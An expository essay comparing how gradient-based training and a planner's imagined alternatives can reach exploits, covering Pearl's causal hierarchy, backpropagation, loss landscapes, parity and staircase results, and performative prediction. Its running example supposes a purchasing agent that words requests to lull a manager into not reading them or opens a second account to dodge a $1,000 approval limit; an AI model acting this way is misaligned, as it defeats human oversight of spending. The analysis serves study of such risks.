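# Gradients as local counterfactuals and a planner's imagined alternatives: which exploits each can reach

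## Training, exploits and counterfactual questions

A machine-learning system can come to exploit a flaw in its task, scoring or safeguards in two ways. Training can produce the exploit by adjusting the system's internal numbers in small steps that improve its score. The system can also find the flaw while in use, by predicting the results of various actions and choosing an action based on those predictions. Each way depends on a "what if" question, and the two questions differ in which flaws they can reveal.

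### Models, training and agents

In machine learning, a model is a large formula that turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into a label or a chess position into a move. The output depends on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that run into the billions in large systems. A training loop sets these parameters automatically. It runs the model on some data and computes a loss, a number that scores how badly the model did. It then computes the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes slightly, and uses it to nudge each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The loop then repeats with more data. This way of adjusting the parameters is called gradient descent.

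Training is simplest when the data contain the right answers, as labeled photographs do. Actions often have no right answer to compare with, so designers supply a reward, a number for how well things turned out, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the expected reward. This is called reinforcement learning. It improves a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation.

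Run time is the period when people use the model and its parameters stay fixed. An agent is a system that acts over many steps at run time, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. The essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes training from acting. A training procedure can try one set of parameters after another, score each, and discard all but the last. A guided missile has only one flight, so every correction affects the result. The essay acknowledges that the distinction is less clear when the system that acts also runs a search. A chess program plays only one move per turn, but it examines many before choosing. Such a program contains a planner, a process that predicts the results of candidate actions, scores them and picks one.

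### Exploits and reach

An exploit is behaviour that scores well on a measure, or passes a safeguard, while defeating its purpose. For example, a pupil who memorises a leaked answer sheet gets full marks in an arithmetic test but still cannot add. A clerk who needs a manager's signature for any payment above $1,000 splits an $1,800 bill into two payments of $900, so each is within the limit and the manager doesn't see the bill.

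Exploits appeared in machine learning well before neural networks dominated the field. In the 1970s, the computer scientist John Holland began work on learning classifier systems, programs made of many small rules that compete for influence. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on how learning systems turn feedback into improvement, describes a flaw in an early design called the "bucket brigade". A rule that produced a good output received a payment in a virtual currency. It passed money back to the rules that had activated it, and they did the same, so that every rule in a useful chain would earn money. But a rule could also earn money by activating useful rules without contributing anything. Suppose rule B gives good answers, and rule A does the groundwork that B needs. A third rule that merely activates B when B would have run anyway collects money alongside A. The essay calls such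 rules parasites and reports that the problem proved difficult to solve.

No rule in such a system represents the payment scheme, so a rule can exploit the scheme without any intention to do so. The scheme could be exploited because it paid whatever had activated a successful rule and never tested whether the success would have happened without the activation.

A given process may not find every exploit that exists. A process *reaches* an exploit if it would find it with the samples and computation it has, where a sample is one piece of experience, such as a training example or an action tried. In *The Book of Why*, an introduction to causal reasoning for general readers, Pearl and Mackenzie discuss a scaled-up version of the pupil's trick, in which a machine passes a test of causal understanding by storing every possible question with its answer. They object that the list would be too long.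 They count roughly 30 million questions for ten yes-or-no variables, and with enough variables the list would exceed any possible memory. Their objection holds for large tests, but 30 million short answers fit comfortably on a laptop. Whether a process can reach this exploit therefore depends on the size of the test and the resources the process has. In most searches of any interest, trying every candidate would take far too long, so reach depends on which candidates the search gets to.

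### Pearl's three levels

A counterfactual is, broadly, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which he describes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) as association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). Researchers still start from this scheme. For example, *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) takes it as the standard framework before proposing a refinement.

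*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented medical example to put a number on each level of the hierarchy. A quarter of the patients with some disease have a natural resistance to it, which nobody can observe. Resistant patients all survive if they take a certain drug, and 70% of them survive without it. The other patients all die if they take the drug, and 30% of them survive without it. High blood pressure occurs in 95% of the resistant patients and in none of the others. Doctors are trying to treat the blood pressure, so they give the drug to 90% of the patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without it. We write $X=1$ for taking the drug and $Y=1$ for surviving, and consider 10,000 patients.

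Observing means using the fact that a patient took the drug to estimate that patient's chance of survival. In the records, 2,150 of the 2,900 patients who took it lived, so $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ is about 0.74. Of the 7,100 who did not take it, 2,270 lived, which is about 0.32, so the drug looks excellent.

**Intervening.** Pearl writes the probability that a person would survive if health officials gave the drug to everyone as $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$, where "do" marks a value that somebody imposes rather than observes. To compute it, we replace the rule by which doctors prescribe with "everyone gets the drug" and leave every other mechanism unchanged. Only the resistant quarter would survive, so the probability is 0.25. If the officials withheld the drug from everyone, it would be 0.40. The drug therefore lowers survival on average. The records suggested the opposite because the doctors were unknowingly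 giving the drug mostly to people it helps.

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case. For example, if a patient did not get the drug and died, would that patient have lived with it? The probability is written $P(Y_{X=1}=1 \mid X=0, Y=0)$, with the imagined treatment in the subscript and the facts after the bar. Of the 4,830 patients who went untreated and died, the drug would have saved only the 105 resistant ones, so the probability is about 0.02.

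The action is the same in the last two cases, but the answers are 0.25 and 0.02 because the death is evidence about the patient. Someone who died untreated probably had no resistance. A question about a particular case therefore takes an extra step. We use what happened to narrow down the hidden facts before we change the one thing and run the mechanisms again. No trial can measure the answer directly, since nobody can go back and treat a patient who has already died.

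Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from a lower level are almost never enough to answer a question at a higher one, however much data there is. Extra knowledge about the mechanisms can make an answer possible, and anyone who had the full description of the invented disease could compute all three numbers without running a trial. An answer to a "what if" question has to come either from trying the change or from a model of how the system works.

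In this scheme, Pearl placed nearly all the machine learning of his day at the level of association, because it fitted curves to passively collected data. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning one level up, because its agents act and observe the results. In 2018, Pearl made the stronger claim that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before. He thought these machines lacked a model of their environment that they could consult.

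### Two "what if" questions

Training by gradient descent depends on what would happen if a parameter inside the system were slightly different, whereas a planner depends on what would happen if it took an action in the world that it has never taken. That action can be as unlike the system's past behaviour as the planner can represent.

For a prediction task, the training program has the model's entire formula and the data, so it can calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in a parameter without guessing about the outside world. But the result of an untried action depends on the world, and a planner can predict it only with its world model, its internal means of predicting what its actions would lead to, which can be wrong. Each course of action the planner evaluates by simulation, without carrying it out, is an imagined alternative.

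The planner's question and the question about a parameter are both counterfactual in the broad sense, but Pearl's narrower labels can mislead here. Although a planner imagines alternatives, it usually does so to predict what would happen if it acted now, which is a question about intervening. Pearl and Mackenzie put planning on the middle level. Their example is a tribe preparing a mammoth hunt, in which the hunters use a mental model to change the size of the party from eight to nine and re-estimate the chance of success. The question about a parameter is closer to Pearl's top level when it concerns the loss on an example that the model has already processed, because it changes one number and keeps the example and everything else the same.

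Pearl likened the optimisation of parameters over a stream of inputs to natural selection, which gave eagles superb eyes over millions of years but no telescopes. Humans built telescopes within about a thousand years because they could manipulate a mental picture of their surroundings. The comparison suggests that imagination finds solutions that gradual adjustment does not. But it is weak evidence, because natural selection also produced the brains that do the imagining, and gradient descent may likewise produce a model that plans.

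### Two meanings of "distant"

It is tempting to say that training finds nearby exploits and planning finds distant ones. "Distant" has two senses here, and they come apart.

An exploit can be far from a system's present behaviour, in the sense that neither the system nor slightly altered versions of it would do it except very rarely. *Selection vs Control* describes local search as considering only small modifications of the option just examined, and gradient descent is a search of that kind.

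An exploit's payoff can also arrive long after the actions that earned it. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) describe linking actions to their long-term consequences as a longstanding challenge for the field. If the decisive action comes at step 12 and the reward at step 32, the reward might also be credited to anything the agent did in between, or to luck. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) use counterfactual questions to try to separate an agent's skill from the randomness of its surroundings.

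The kind of training affects whether a model learns to accept a worse result now for a better one later. *Partial Agency*, an essay on systems that pursue a goal through only some of the channels open to them, argues that training on labelled examples gives a model little incentive to answer slightly worse now to make a later question easier, because the later gain does not specially strengthen whatever produced the worse answer. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, does keep track of rewards across time. The essay offers this argument as a rough intuition and asks whether anyone can formalize it.

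Suppose a purchasing agent is in training, under the same $1,000 limit as the clerk. It might start wording its requests to the manager slightly more reassuringly, which is a small change from its present behaviour, but the manager would only stop reading the requests three months later. Opening a second account with a separate limit, which the agent has never done, would be a much larger change, but the payment would clear within a minute.

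A training method that credits rewards over longer stretches might teach the agent to use the reassuring wording. It would not teach the agent to open a second account if the agent never opens one, because there would be no reward to assign. The agent would be even less likely to discover this exploit if opening the account took five unfamiliar steps, with no reward for completing only some of them. A planner could consider opening a second account without ever having done so, if its world model covers what a second account would do.

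## The gradient as an answer about small parameter changes

### What the gradient measures

Once we fix the data, a model's loss depends only on its parameters. We write $\theta$ for the list of all $n$ parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the loss. To find the effect of one parameter, $\theta_i$, we move it by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, leave the others alone, and divide the change in the loss by $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, the ratio settles at a value called the partial derivative:

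$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{L(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_i + \varepsilon, \dots, \theta_n) - L(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The gradient, written $\nabla L(\theta)$, is the list of these $n$ rates. It gives a prediction of the loss after any small change. If $\delta$ is a list of changes, one for each parameter, then

$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta) \cdot \delta$$

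where the dot means that we multiply each rate by the matching change and add up the results. If the rates are 3 and −2 and the changes are 0.01 and 0.02, the predicted change in the loss is 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01. This is the first-order approximation. It treats the loss as a straight slope and ignores any curvature.

Training uses the step $\delta = -\eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number. The predicted change is $-\eta$ times the sum of the squared rates, so it is negative unless every rate is zero. No other step of the same length has a larger predicted drop.

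Each rate measures a counterfactual difference: how much the loss would have changed, per unit of change in one parameter, if that parameter had been slightly higher when the model processed these examples. Everything else stays the same, including the random draws. Many training programs add randomness, for instance by switching off a random tenth of a network's internal units at each step. If the altered model got different draws from the original, the difference in loss would come partly from the draws and not only from the parameter.

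The gradient the training program computes is exact up to rounding, but it describes only the effect of a vanishingly small parameter change. It also leaves out any effect the parameter might have on which data arrive.

### Backpropagation on a two-parameter network

Backpropagation computes how fast the loss changes with each parameter from a single run of the model, by working backwards through the stored calculation. The more obvious method is to change one parameter, run the model again and compare the losses, but this requires another run for each parameter. A network with two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, is enough to show how backpropagation works.

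The network multiplies its input $x$ by $w_1$ to get $z$. It then applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, to get $h$. Finally it multiplies $h$ by $w_2$ to get the output $\hat{y}$. The loss is $(\hat{y} - y)^2$, where $y$ is the right answer. Suppose $x = 2$, $y = 1$, $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 3$. The forward run gives $z = 1$, $h = 1$ and $\hat{y} = 3$, so the loss is 4. The program stores these values and then works back from the loss:

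1. The loss changes at the rate $2(\hat{y} - y) = 4$ as the output changes.
2. The output changes at the rate $h = 1$ as $w_2$ changes, so the rate for $w_2$ is 4 × 1 = 4.
3. The output changes at the rate $w_2 = 3$ as $h$ changes, so the rate for $h$ is 4 × 3 = 12.
4. Because $z$ is positive, ReLU passes changes through unaltered, and the rate for $z$ is also 12.
5. $z$ changes at the rate $x = 2$ as $w_1$ changes, so the rate for $w_1$ is 12 × 2 = 24.

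The gradient is therefore (24, 4). We can check it by changing one weight at a time and recomputing the loss. Raising $w_1$ to 0.51 gives a loss of 4.2436, an increase of 0.2436 against a predicted 0.24. Raising $w_2$ to 3.01 gives 4.0401, an increase of 0.0401 against a predicted 0.04.

The saving comes from reusing intermediate results. Both parameters used the 4 from step 1. If a thousand parameters fed into $h$, all of them would use the 12 from step 3, and the program would compute it only once. Testing the parameters separately repeats nearly the whole calculation each time. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, reports that separate testing takes $n + 1$ runs of the function. The answers are still only approximate, because a very small test change loses accuracy to rounding and a larger one loses it to curvature. At one second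 per run, computing one gradient this way for a model with a billion parameters would take almost 32 years.

Backpropagation computes the gradient with a small multiple of the computation needed to run the function once, however many parameters there are. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) presents Baur and Strassen's 1983 result that, for functions built from additions and multiplications, the gradient takes at most five times as many operations as the function. Backpropagation needs extra memory, though, because the backward pass uses stored intermediate values. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) notes that this storage can grow in proportion to the number of operations.

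The technique also has a forward version, which needs no backward pass. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) explains that each forward pass gives the rate of change along one chosen direction, which is a particular combination of parameter changes. Getting the rates for all $n$ parameters would take $n$ passes. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) recommends the backward version whenever a function has more inputs than outputs. A loss is such a function because it has $n$ parameters as inputs and a single output.

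A gradient includes every parameter, but it doesn't account for how changes to different parameters interact. Suppose both parameters of the network are zero, so the output is 0 and the loss is 1. Changing $w_1$ alone has no effect because $w_2$ is still zero, and changing $w_2$ alone has no effect because $h$ is still zero. Both rates are therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the parameters unchanged. But if both parameters move to 0.1, the output becomes 0.02 and the loss falls to 0.9604. The first-order approximation misses this improvement because it only adds up the effects of separate changes.

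### A loss with two valleys

The approximation also fails over long distances, even with a single parameter. Take the loss

$$L(\theta) = (\theta^2 - 1)^2 + 0.3\,\theta$$

and start at $\theta = 1.2$, where the loss is 0.55. The slope is $4\theta(\theta^2 - 1) + 0.3$, which is 2.412 at that point. A positive slope means that the parameter should go down. The table compares the first-order prediction with the truth for three steps.

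| Step | New $\theta$ | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.19 | −0.0241 | −0.0235 |
| −0.1 | 1.10 | −0.241 | −0.180 |
| −2.24 | −1.04 | −5.40 | −0.86 |

A step ten times as long makes the error about ninety times as large, because for short steps the error grows roughly with the square of the length. The prediction for the longest step is useless because it puts the loss near −4.8, and this function never goes below −0.31.

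The loss at $\theta = -1.04$ is much lower than at the start, and the prediction has the right sign, but only by accident. The slope at $\theta = 1.2$ contains no information about the function beyond that neighbourhood, so a different function could have the same slope there and no second valley.

With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent moves $\theta$ from 1.2 to 1.079, then 1.029, then 1.002, and settles near 0.96 with a loss of 0.29. The better minimum, near −1.04 with a loss of −0.31, is on the other side of a hill that peaks near $\theta = 0.075$ with a loss of 1.01, so every small step towards it from 0.96 raises the loss. Evaluating the loss directly at −1.04 would reveal the improvement. With one parameter, trying a grid of values would soon find that minimum, but such a grid is impossible with a billion parameters.

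### Why training is not confined to the nearest valley

Training can change a model greatly even though each gradient describes only the effect of small parameter changes. The training program computes a new gradient after each step, and over a large training run these steps can turn a network that outputs noise into one that writes working programs. Small steps need a path along which the loss keeps falling, so training can reach an exploit that looks nothing like the model's present behaviour if a chain of intermediate versions leads to it and each scores a little better than the last.

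Real training doesn't always move downhill either. In the one-parameter example, one large step with a learning rate of 0.5 takes $\theta$ from 1.2 to −0.006, just past the top of the hill. Small steps from there lead down to −1.04. Training programs often start with a high learning rate and lower it later, so such jumps can happen early.

Many programs also use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, so that the parameters behave like a heavy ball. A ball released at 1.2 cannot roll over the hill, because the loss there is 0.55 and the loss at the top of the hill is 1.01. A ball released at 1.5, where the loss is 2.01, can get over if friction is low enough.

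Noise has a similar effect. Most programs compute each gradient on a small random sample of the data, which makes the steps wander. The parameter has to climb by 0.72, from 0.29 to 1.01, to leave the shallow valley, and by 1.32 to leave the deep one. Noise of a given size therefore moves it out of the shallow valley more often, which favours the better minimum in the long run.

Having very many parameters probably matters more than any of this. Suppose we add just one, $\varphi$, to the example:

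$$L(\theta, \varphi) = (\theta^2 + \varphi^2 - 1)^2 + 0.3\,\theta$$

With $\varphi = 0$ this is the old loss, including the hill. But the low ground now forms a ring around the hill, sloping gently down from the shallow valley to the deep one. The old minimum at $\theta = 0.96$, $\varphi = 0$ is now a saddle point, where the gradient is zero and the loss curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another. If noise moves $\varphi$ to 0.001, gradient descent increases it further. At a learning rate of 0.05, $\varphi$ needs about 300 steps to grow from 0.001 to 0.1. The loss falls by less than 0.002 during those steps, so anyone watching it would think training had finished. A few hundred more steps take the parameters round the ring to the deep valley.

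A point can trap gradient descent permanently only if it is a minimum in every direction, and a large model has a huge number of directions. How far this removes the problem depends on the model. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mathematical results. In deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications with no nonlinearity such as ReLU between them, every local minimum is as good as the best one. Very wide networks have no bad valleys, though the proofs require far more parameters than is realistic. Some ordinary nonlinear networks have local minima that are worse than the best one. Local minima are therefore a weak general objection to the idea that training could reach a distant exploit, but nobody has shown that they never prevent this.

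### Parity functions

A more serious obstacle is a target for which the gradient is almost uninformative from the start. The standard example is the parity function. Suppose a hidden subset of $d$ switches controls a lamp, as when a hallway has a switch at each end. Flipping a switch always changes the lamp if the switch is in the subset and does nothing otherwise. If each switch position is written as $+1$ or $-1$, and the lamp as $+1$ for on and $-1$ for off, the lamp's value is the product of the values of the switches in the subset.

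Now suppose a model has to learn the rule from records, each with a random setting of all the switches and the state of the lamp. No single switch helps predict the lamp, which is on half the time whether that switch is up or down. Pairs don't help either if the subset has three switches. Even someone who knows all but one of the switches in the subset can only guess, because the last one flips the answer half the time.

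The problem itself isn't hard. Someone at the panel could find the subset in $d$ flips by flipping one switch at a time, and each flip is an intervention in Pearl's sense. The records alone are also enough, because each one is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out that eliminating unknowns recovers the subset from a number of records proportional to $d$.

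Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that gradients carry very little of this information. Consider a model with fixed parameters $w$ and a collection $\mathcal{H}$ of possible targets. For each target $h$ we could compute the gradient of the expected loss, $\nabla F_h(w)$. If the gradients differ a lot from one target to another, then the gradient is a good clue to which target is the real one. The theorem limits their average squared distance from their mean:

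$$\mathbb{E}_h \left\| \nabla F_h(w) - \mathbb{E}_{h'} \nabla F_{h'}(w) \right\|^2 \le \frac{G(w)^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

Here $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of possible targets and $G(w)$ bounds how sensitive the model's output is to its parameters.

The reason is easiest to see for squared error, where the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with the derivatives of the model's output. Two different parity functions are uncorrelated, since their product is another parity, which averages to zero over random switch settings. A fixed function can't be strongly correlated with many targets that are uncorrelated with one another, just as an arrow can't point along many perpendicular axes at once. The squared correlations over all the targets add up to at most $G(w)^2$, so their average is at most $G(w)^2$ divided by the number of targets.

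With $d$ switches there are $2^d$ subsets. For 30 switches, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than $G(w)/2^{15}$, or about one part in 33,000. For 100 switches it is about one part in a quadrillion. The bound holds for any architecture, so a larger network helps only if it raises $G(w)$ enormously.

The theorem assumes that the possible targets are uncorrelated over the inputs, with a mean square of at most 1, and that the loss is squared error or one of a family of classification losses. It applies to a target drawn at random from the collection. The paper also reports an experiment consistent with the theorem, using a network with one layer of $10d$ ReLU units, which is large enough to represent any parity of $d$ bits. The network did worse as $d$ grew, and at around 30 bits it did no better than chance in reasonable time.

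This is strong evidence, but not proof, that ordinary training must fail. The expected loss averages over all inputs, but training in practice uses samples, and the gradient on one example depends heavily on its label. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity function from gradients on a list of random inputs. A contrived enough network can even carry out the elimination method while it trains by gradient descent. The formal impossibility results for gradient methods therefore assume a small error in each gradient or a restricted network.

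Results for random subsets also leave open what happens when the subset is known in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues said that the parity of all $d$ bits is learnable with a suitable network that reads its input one bit at a time. Shoshani and Shamir showed that this depends on the network, by studying ordinary networks with one layer of ReLU units, random starting parameters and a little random noise in each training step. For these networks, the number of steps needed to make meaningful progress on any fixed parity, including the parity of all the bits, grows exponentially with the number of bits in the subset. Their proof uses a simple loss that measures correlation with the target, and its guarantee becomes strong only for subsets of several hundred bits, though in practice training fails on much smaller subsets.

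Parities of a few bits are easier to learn. In one test in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), 3 bits out of 20 determined the label, and networks reached perfect accuracy on new inputs from only about 300 training examples. There are just 1,140 ways to choose 3 bits from 20, compared with about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 from 100.

Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that networks learn a parity of $k$ bits out of $n$ in roughly $n^{O(k)}$ steps. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. The gradient has a slightly larger component on the relevant bits than on the others, and the steps gradually amplify this difference long before it shows in the loss. Their analysis therefore rules out the explanation that training finds the answer by luck. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that training has stopped moving towards some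 behaviour. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) builds on Barak and colleagues' account.

Furman and colleagues study both parity and traps in tree tensor networks, which are trees of small tables where each table combines the results of the branches below it. These models can represent every parity, but gradient descent needs more than polynomially many steps for some parity targets. Even so, they prove that every local minimum is a global minimum if the parameters are the smallest that produce the same output. If the parameters start out this way, training with very small steps keeps them so.

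Flat saddle points may be enough to make a target hard to learn, even without bad minima. Furman and colleagues examine one such point for the parity of $n$ bits and show that moving a short distance $r$ away from it lowers the loss by at most a constant times $r^{\,n/2+1}$. For 32 bits and a distance of 0.1, that is a constant times $10^{-17}$. The network with two zero parameters had a milder form of the same difficulty, because it needed two changes together. Furman and colleagues suggest that such saddles slow training down, but they have not proved that training passes close to this one.

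### Staircases

The difficulty of parity comes from the lack of anything to learn along the way, and adding some easier terms to the target can remove it. Compare these two targets, where each $x_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random and the model also sees many irrelevant bits:

$$f(x) = x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\qquad g(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

A model needs all three bits to predict $f$. With only two, its average squared error stays at 1. For $g$, a model that outputs 0 has an average squared error of 3. Learning the term $x_1$ reduces the error to 2, adding $x_1x_2$ reduces it to 1, and adding $x_1x_2x_3$ reduces it to 0.

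The stages also help the gradient. At the start, $x_1$ correlates with $g$ by itself, so the gradient strengthens the units that respond to $x_1$. Once the network has these units, making one of them also depend slightly on $x_2$ produces some of the product $x_1x_2$, which also correlates with $g$. The gradient now picks out $x_2$, which it could hardly distinguish from the irrelevant bits before. The same then happens with $x_3$.

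*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) named such targets staircases and tested a longer one. With 30 input bits, they trained the same five-layer network on the product of ten bits and on the ten-term staircase that ends in that product. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no real progress on the product alone. They also tracked how much of each term the network's output contained, and the terms appeared in order, shortest first. Their proof covers an unusual network with random connections, trained one unit at a time, but the experiment used a standard network and ordinary gradient descent.

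*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) gives a sharper result for targets like $f$ and $g$. A very wide two-layer network that sees each random example once can learn $g$, but not $f$, from a number of examples proportional to $d$, the number of input bits. For a target to be learnable from that many examples, its terms must fit an order in which each adds at most one new bit. This condition is also sufficient, apart from some special coincidences among the coefficients. With more examples, a network can still learn the product of three bits.

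In a follow-up, *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) estimate how many more steps are needed. They define a target's leap as the largest number of new bits that any one term introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that the number of steps grows as $d^{\,k-1}$ for a leap $k$ of at least 2, and as $d$ for a leap of 1. The table applies this to $d = 100$ input bits and ignores constant factors, so only the contrast between the rows is meaningful.

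| Target | Leap | Steps, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | 100 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 10,000 |
| $x_1\cdots x_5 + x_1\cdots x_{10}$ | 5 | $10^{8}$ |
| $x_1\cdots x_{10}$ | 10 | $10^{18}$ |

Adding a single halfway term reduces the training needed to learn the ten-bit product by a factor of ten billion. In a simulation with 100 input bits, the loss alternated between plateaus and sudden drops, and the plateaus were longer when the next term added more new bits.

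The conjecture covers random, independent inputs, a small fixed number of relevant bits, and networks without special structure. The 2023 paper proves a version for Gaussian inputs, two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes the lower bound on the number of steps as still a conjecture for ordinary networks, although it has been proved under particular assumptions.

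Better algorithms need fewer examples to learn a parity, but the number still grows with $r$. *The Generative Leap* (2025) gives an efficient method that learns a Gaussian version of the $r$-bit parity from about $d^{\,r/2}$ examples, and shows that no method in a broad class can use fewer. In the same setting, staircases have an exponent of at most 1.

Rewarding each component of a complicated behaviour may do little to help training combine them. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a target that contains each of its $d$ bits as a separate term, plus the product of half of them. This target meets the definition of a staircase because the product brings in no new bits. But a model that has learned every individual bit still has to find out which half to multiply, which is a parity problem over $d/2$ bits. The results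 for staircases avoid this case by keeping the number of relevant bits small.

Designers sometimes supply the stages themselves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a task in which each example is a set of small images of slanted lines, and the label depends on whether an odd number of the lines slope downwards. They trained one network on this final label alone for 20,000 steps, and another on both the final label and the slope of each line for 2,500 steps. The extra labels made learning much faster, and as the number of images grew, the network without them stopped learning altogether. The researchers attributed this to noisier gradients that carried less information about the target.

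A lock with ten switches that opens only when all ten are right is a more typical exploit than a parity. If a policy sets each switch correctly with probability 0.5, independently, the lock opens once in 1,024 tries on average. The exact gradient is small but points the right way, since raising any one of the ten probabilities raises the chance of success at a rate of 1/512. When each probability reaches 0.9, the rate is about 0.39. Under a parity rule, where the lock opens whenever an even number of switches are wrong, the rate at 0.5 would be exactly zero for every switch.

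The purchasing agent's second account, with five unfamiliar steps and no reward until the last, resembles the ten-switch lock. The exact gradient would slightly favour each step, but an estimate based on actions the agent has tried would favour none of them until the agent completed all five. If the task happened to give intermediate rewards for filling in forms and registering with new banks, training could strengthen those habits one after another, making the remaining steps much easier to find.

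## What a gradient holds fixed

A training program computes each gradient from the data it already has. It treats the examples, the right answers and the scoring rule as constants, even if the model's behaviour affects which data arrive next. Such effects are common. Traffic forecasts change which roads drivers take, and a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model could therefore lower its loss by changing the data instead of predicting them better, but the gradient does not push it to do so.

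### The term that training drops

Let $D(\theta)$ be the data that arrive when people use a model with parameters $\theta$. The loss is then $L(\theta, D(\theta))$, and the parameters affect it both through the model's answers and through the data used to score them. To separate the two effects, let $\theta'$ be the parameters that generated the data. The full rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L(\theta, D(\theta)) = \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta} L(\theta, D(\theta'))\right|_{\theta'=\theta} + \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta'} L(\theta, D(\theta'))\right|_{\theta'=\theta}$$

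The first term keeps the data fixed, and the second measures how the loss changes because the data respond. Ordinary training uses the first term and drops the second. Backpropagation works backward through a stored calculation that starts when the program loads the data, so it never reaches the events that produced them. Ordinary training therefore treats the data as constant by default, and programmers can make it treat other quantities the same way with an instruction called a stop-gradient.

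Computing the second term requires knowledge of the world. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict, and assumes that whoever uses the model generally doesn't know how the data would respond to a different one. It likens $D(\theta)$ to the result of an intervention, in Pearl's sense, setting the parameters to $\theta$. Finding $D(\theta)$ therefore requires either trying those parameters or having a model of how people react.

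In a simplified version of their main example, a coin's bias depends on the forecast. The model predicts heads with probability $0.5 + \theta$, and the coin lands heads with probability $0.7 + 0.2\,\theta$. With squared error as the loss, the first term is $1.6\,\theta - 0.4$ and the second is $-0.4\,\theta$. Training stops where the first term is zero, but the loss is lowest where the two terms sum to zero.

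| | $\theta$ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance | Loss | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Lowest loss | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

Perdomo and colleagues call the first of these models performatively stable because it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining it on those data would change nothing. The second is performatively optimal because no other model has a lower loss once the data have responded to the model. The optimal model exaggerates, since a more extreme forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. If the aim is an accurate forecast, this exaggeration is an exploit, and dropping the second term keeps training from leading to it.

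Dropping the term doesn't stop the model from influencing the coin. If $\theta$ starts at 0, the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Retraining to the best fit gives $\theta = 0.2$, which raises the chance of heads to 74%, and the next two rounds give $\theta = 0.24$ and $\theta = 0.248$. The chance of heads ends up at 75%, although no training step rewarded making the coin more lopsided.

Retraining doesn't always converge. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Each round of retraining then fits the previous outcome, and the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if $\varepsilon < m/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the data shift per unit of change in the parameters, $m$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ bounds how quickly the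 loss's gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Taking small gradient steps instead of refitting completely converges to the same model under a somewhat stricter condition.

They also show that every stable model is within $2L_z\varepsilon/m$ of every optimal one, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. So the dropped term hardly matters if the data barely respond to the model, but it can matter a lot otherwise. Because stable models can be far from optimal, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) develop methods that minimise the full loss in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), treats the stable model as a good approximation only under certain assumptions.

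Large neural networks generally lack the minimum curvature that these guarantees need. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by making the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This fits most applications better, since people react to a model's outputs, and different parameters can produce the same outputs.

### Making the next question easier

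The coin's outcome depends on the forecast about it. A model might also answer one question worse to make a later one easier, but Abram Demski argues in *Partial Agency* that gradient descent on labelled examples does little to encourage this.

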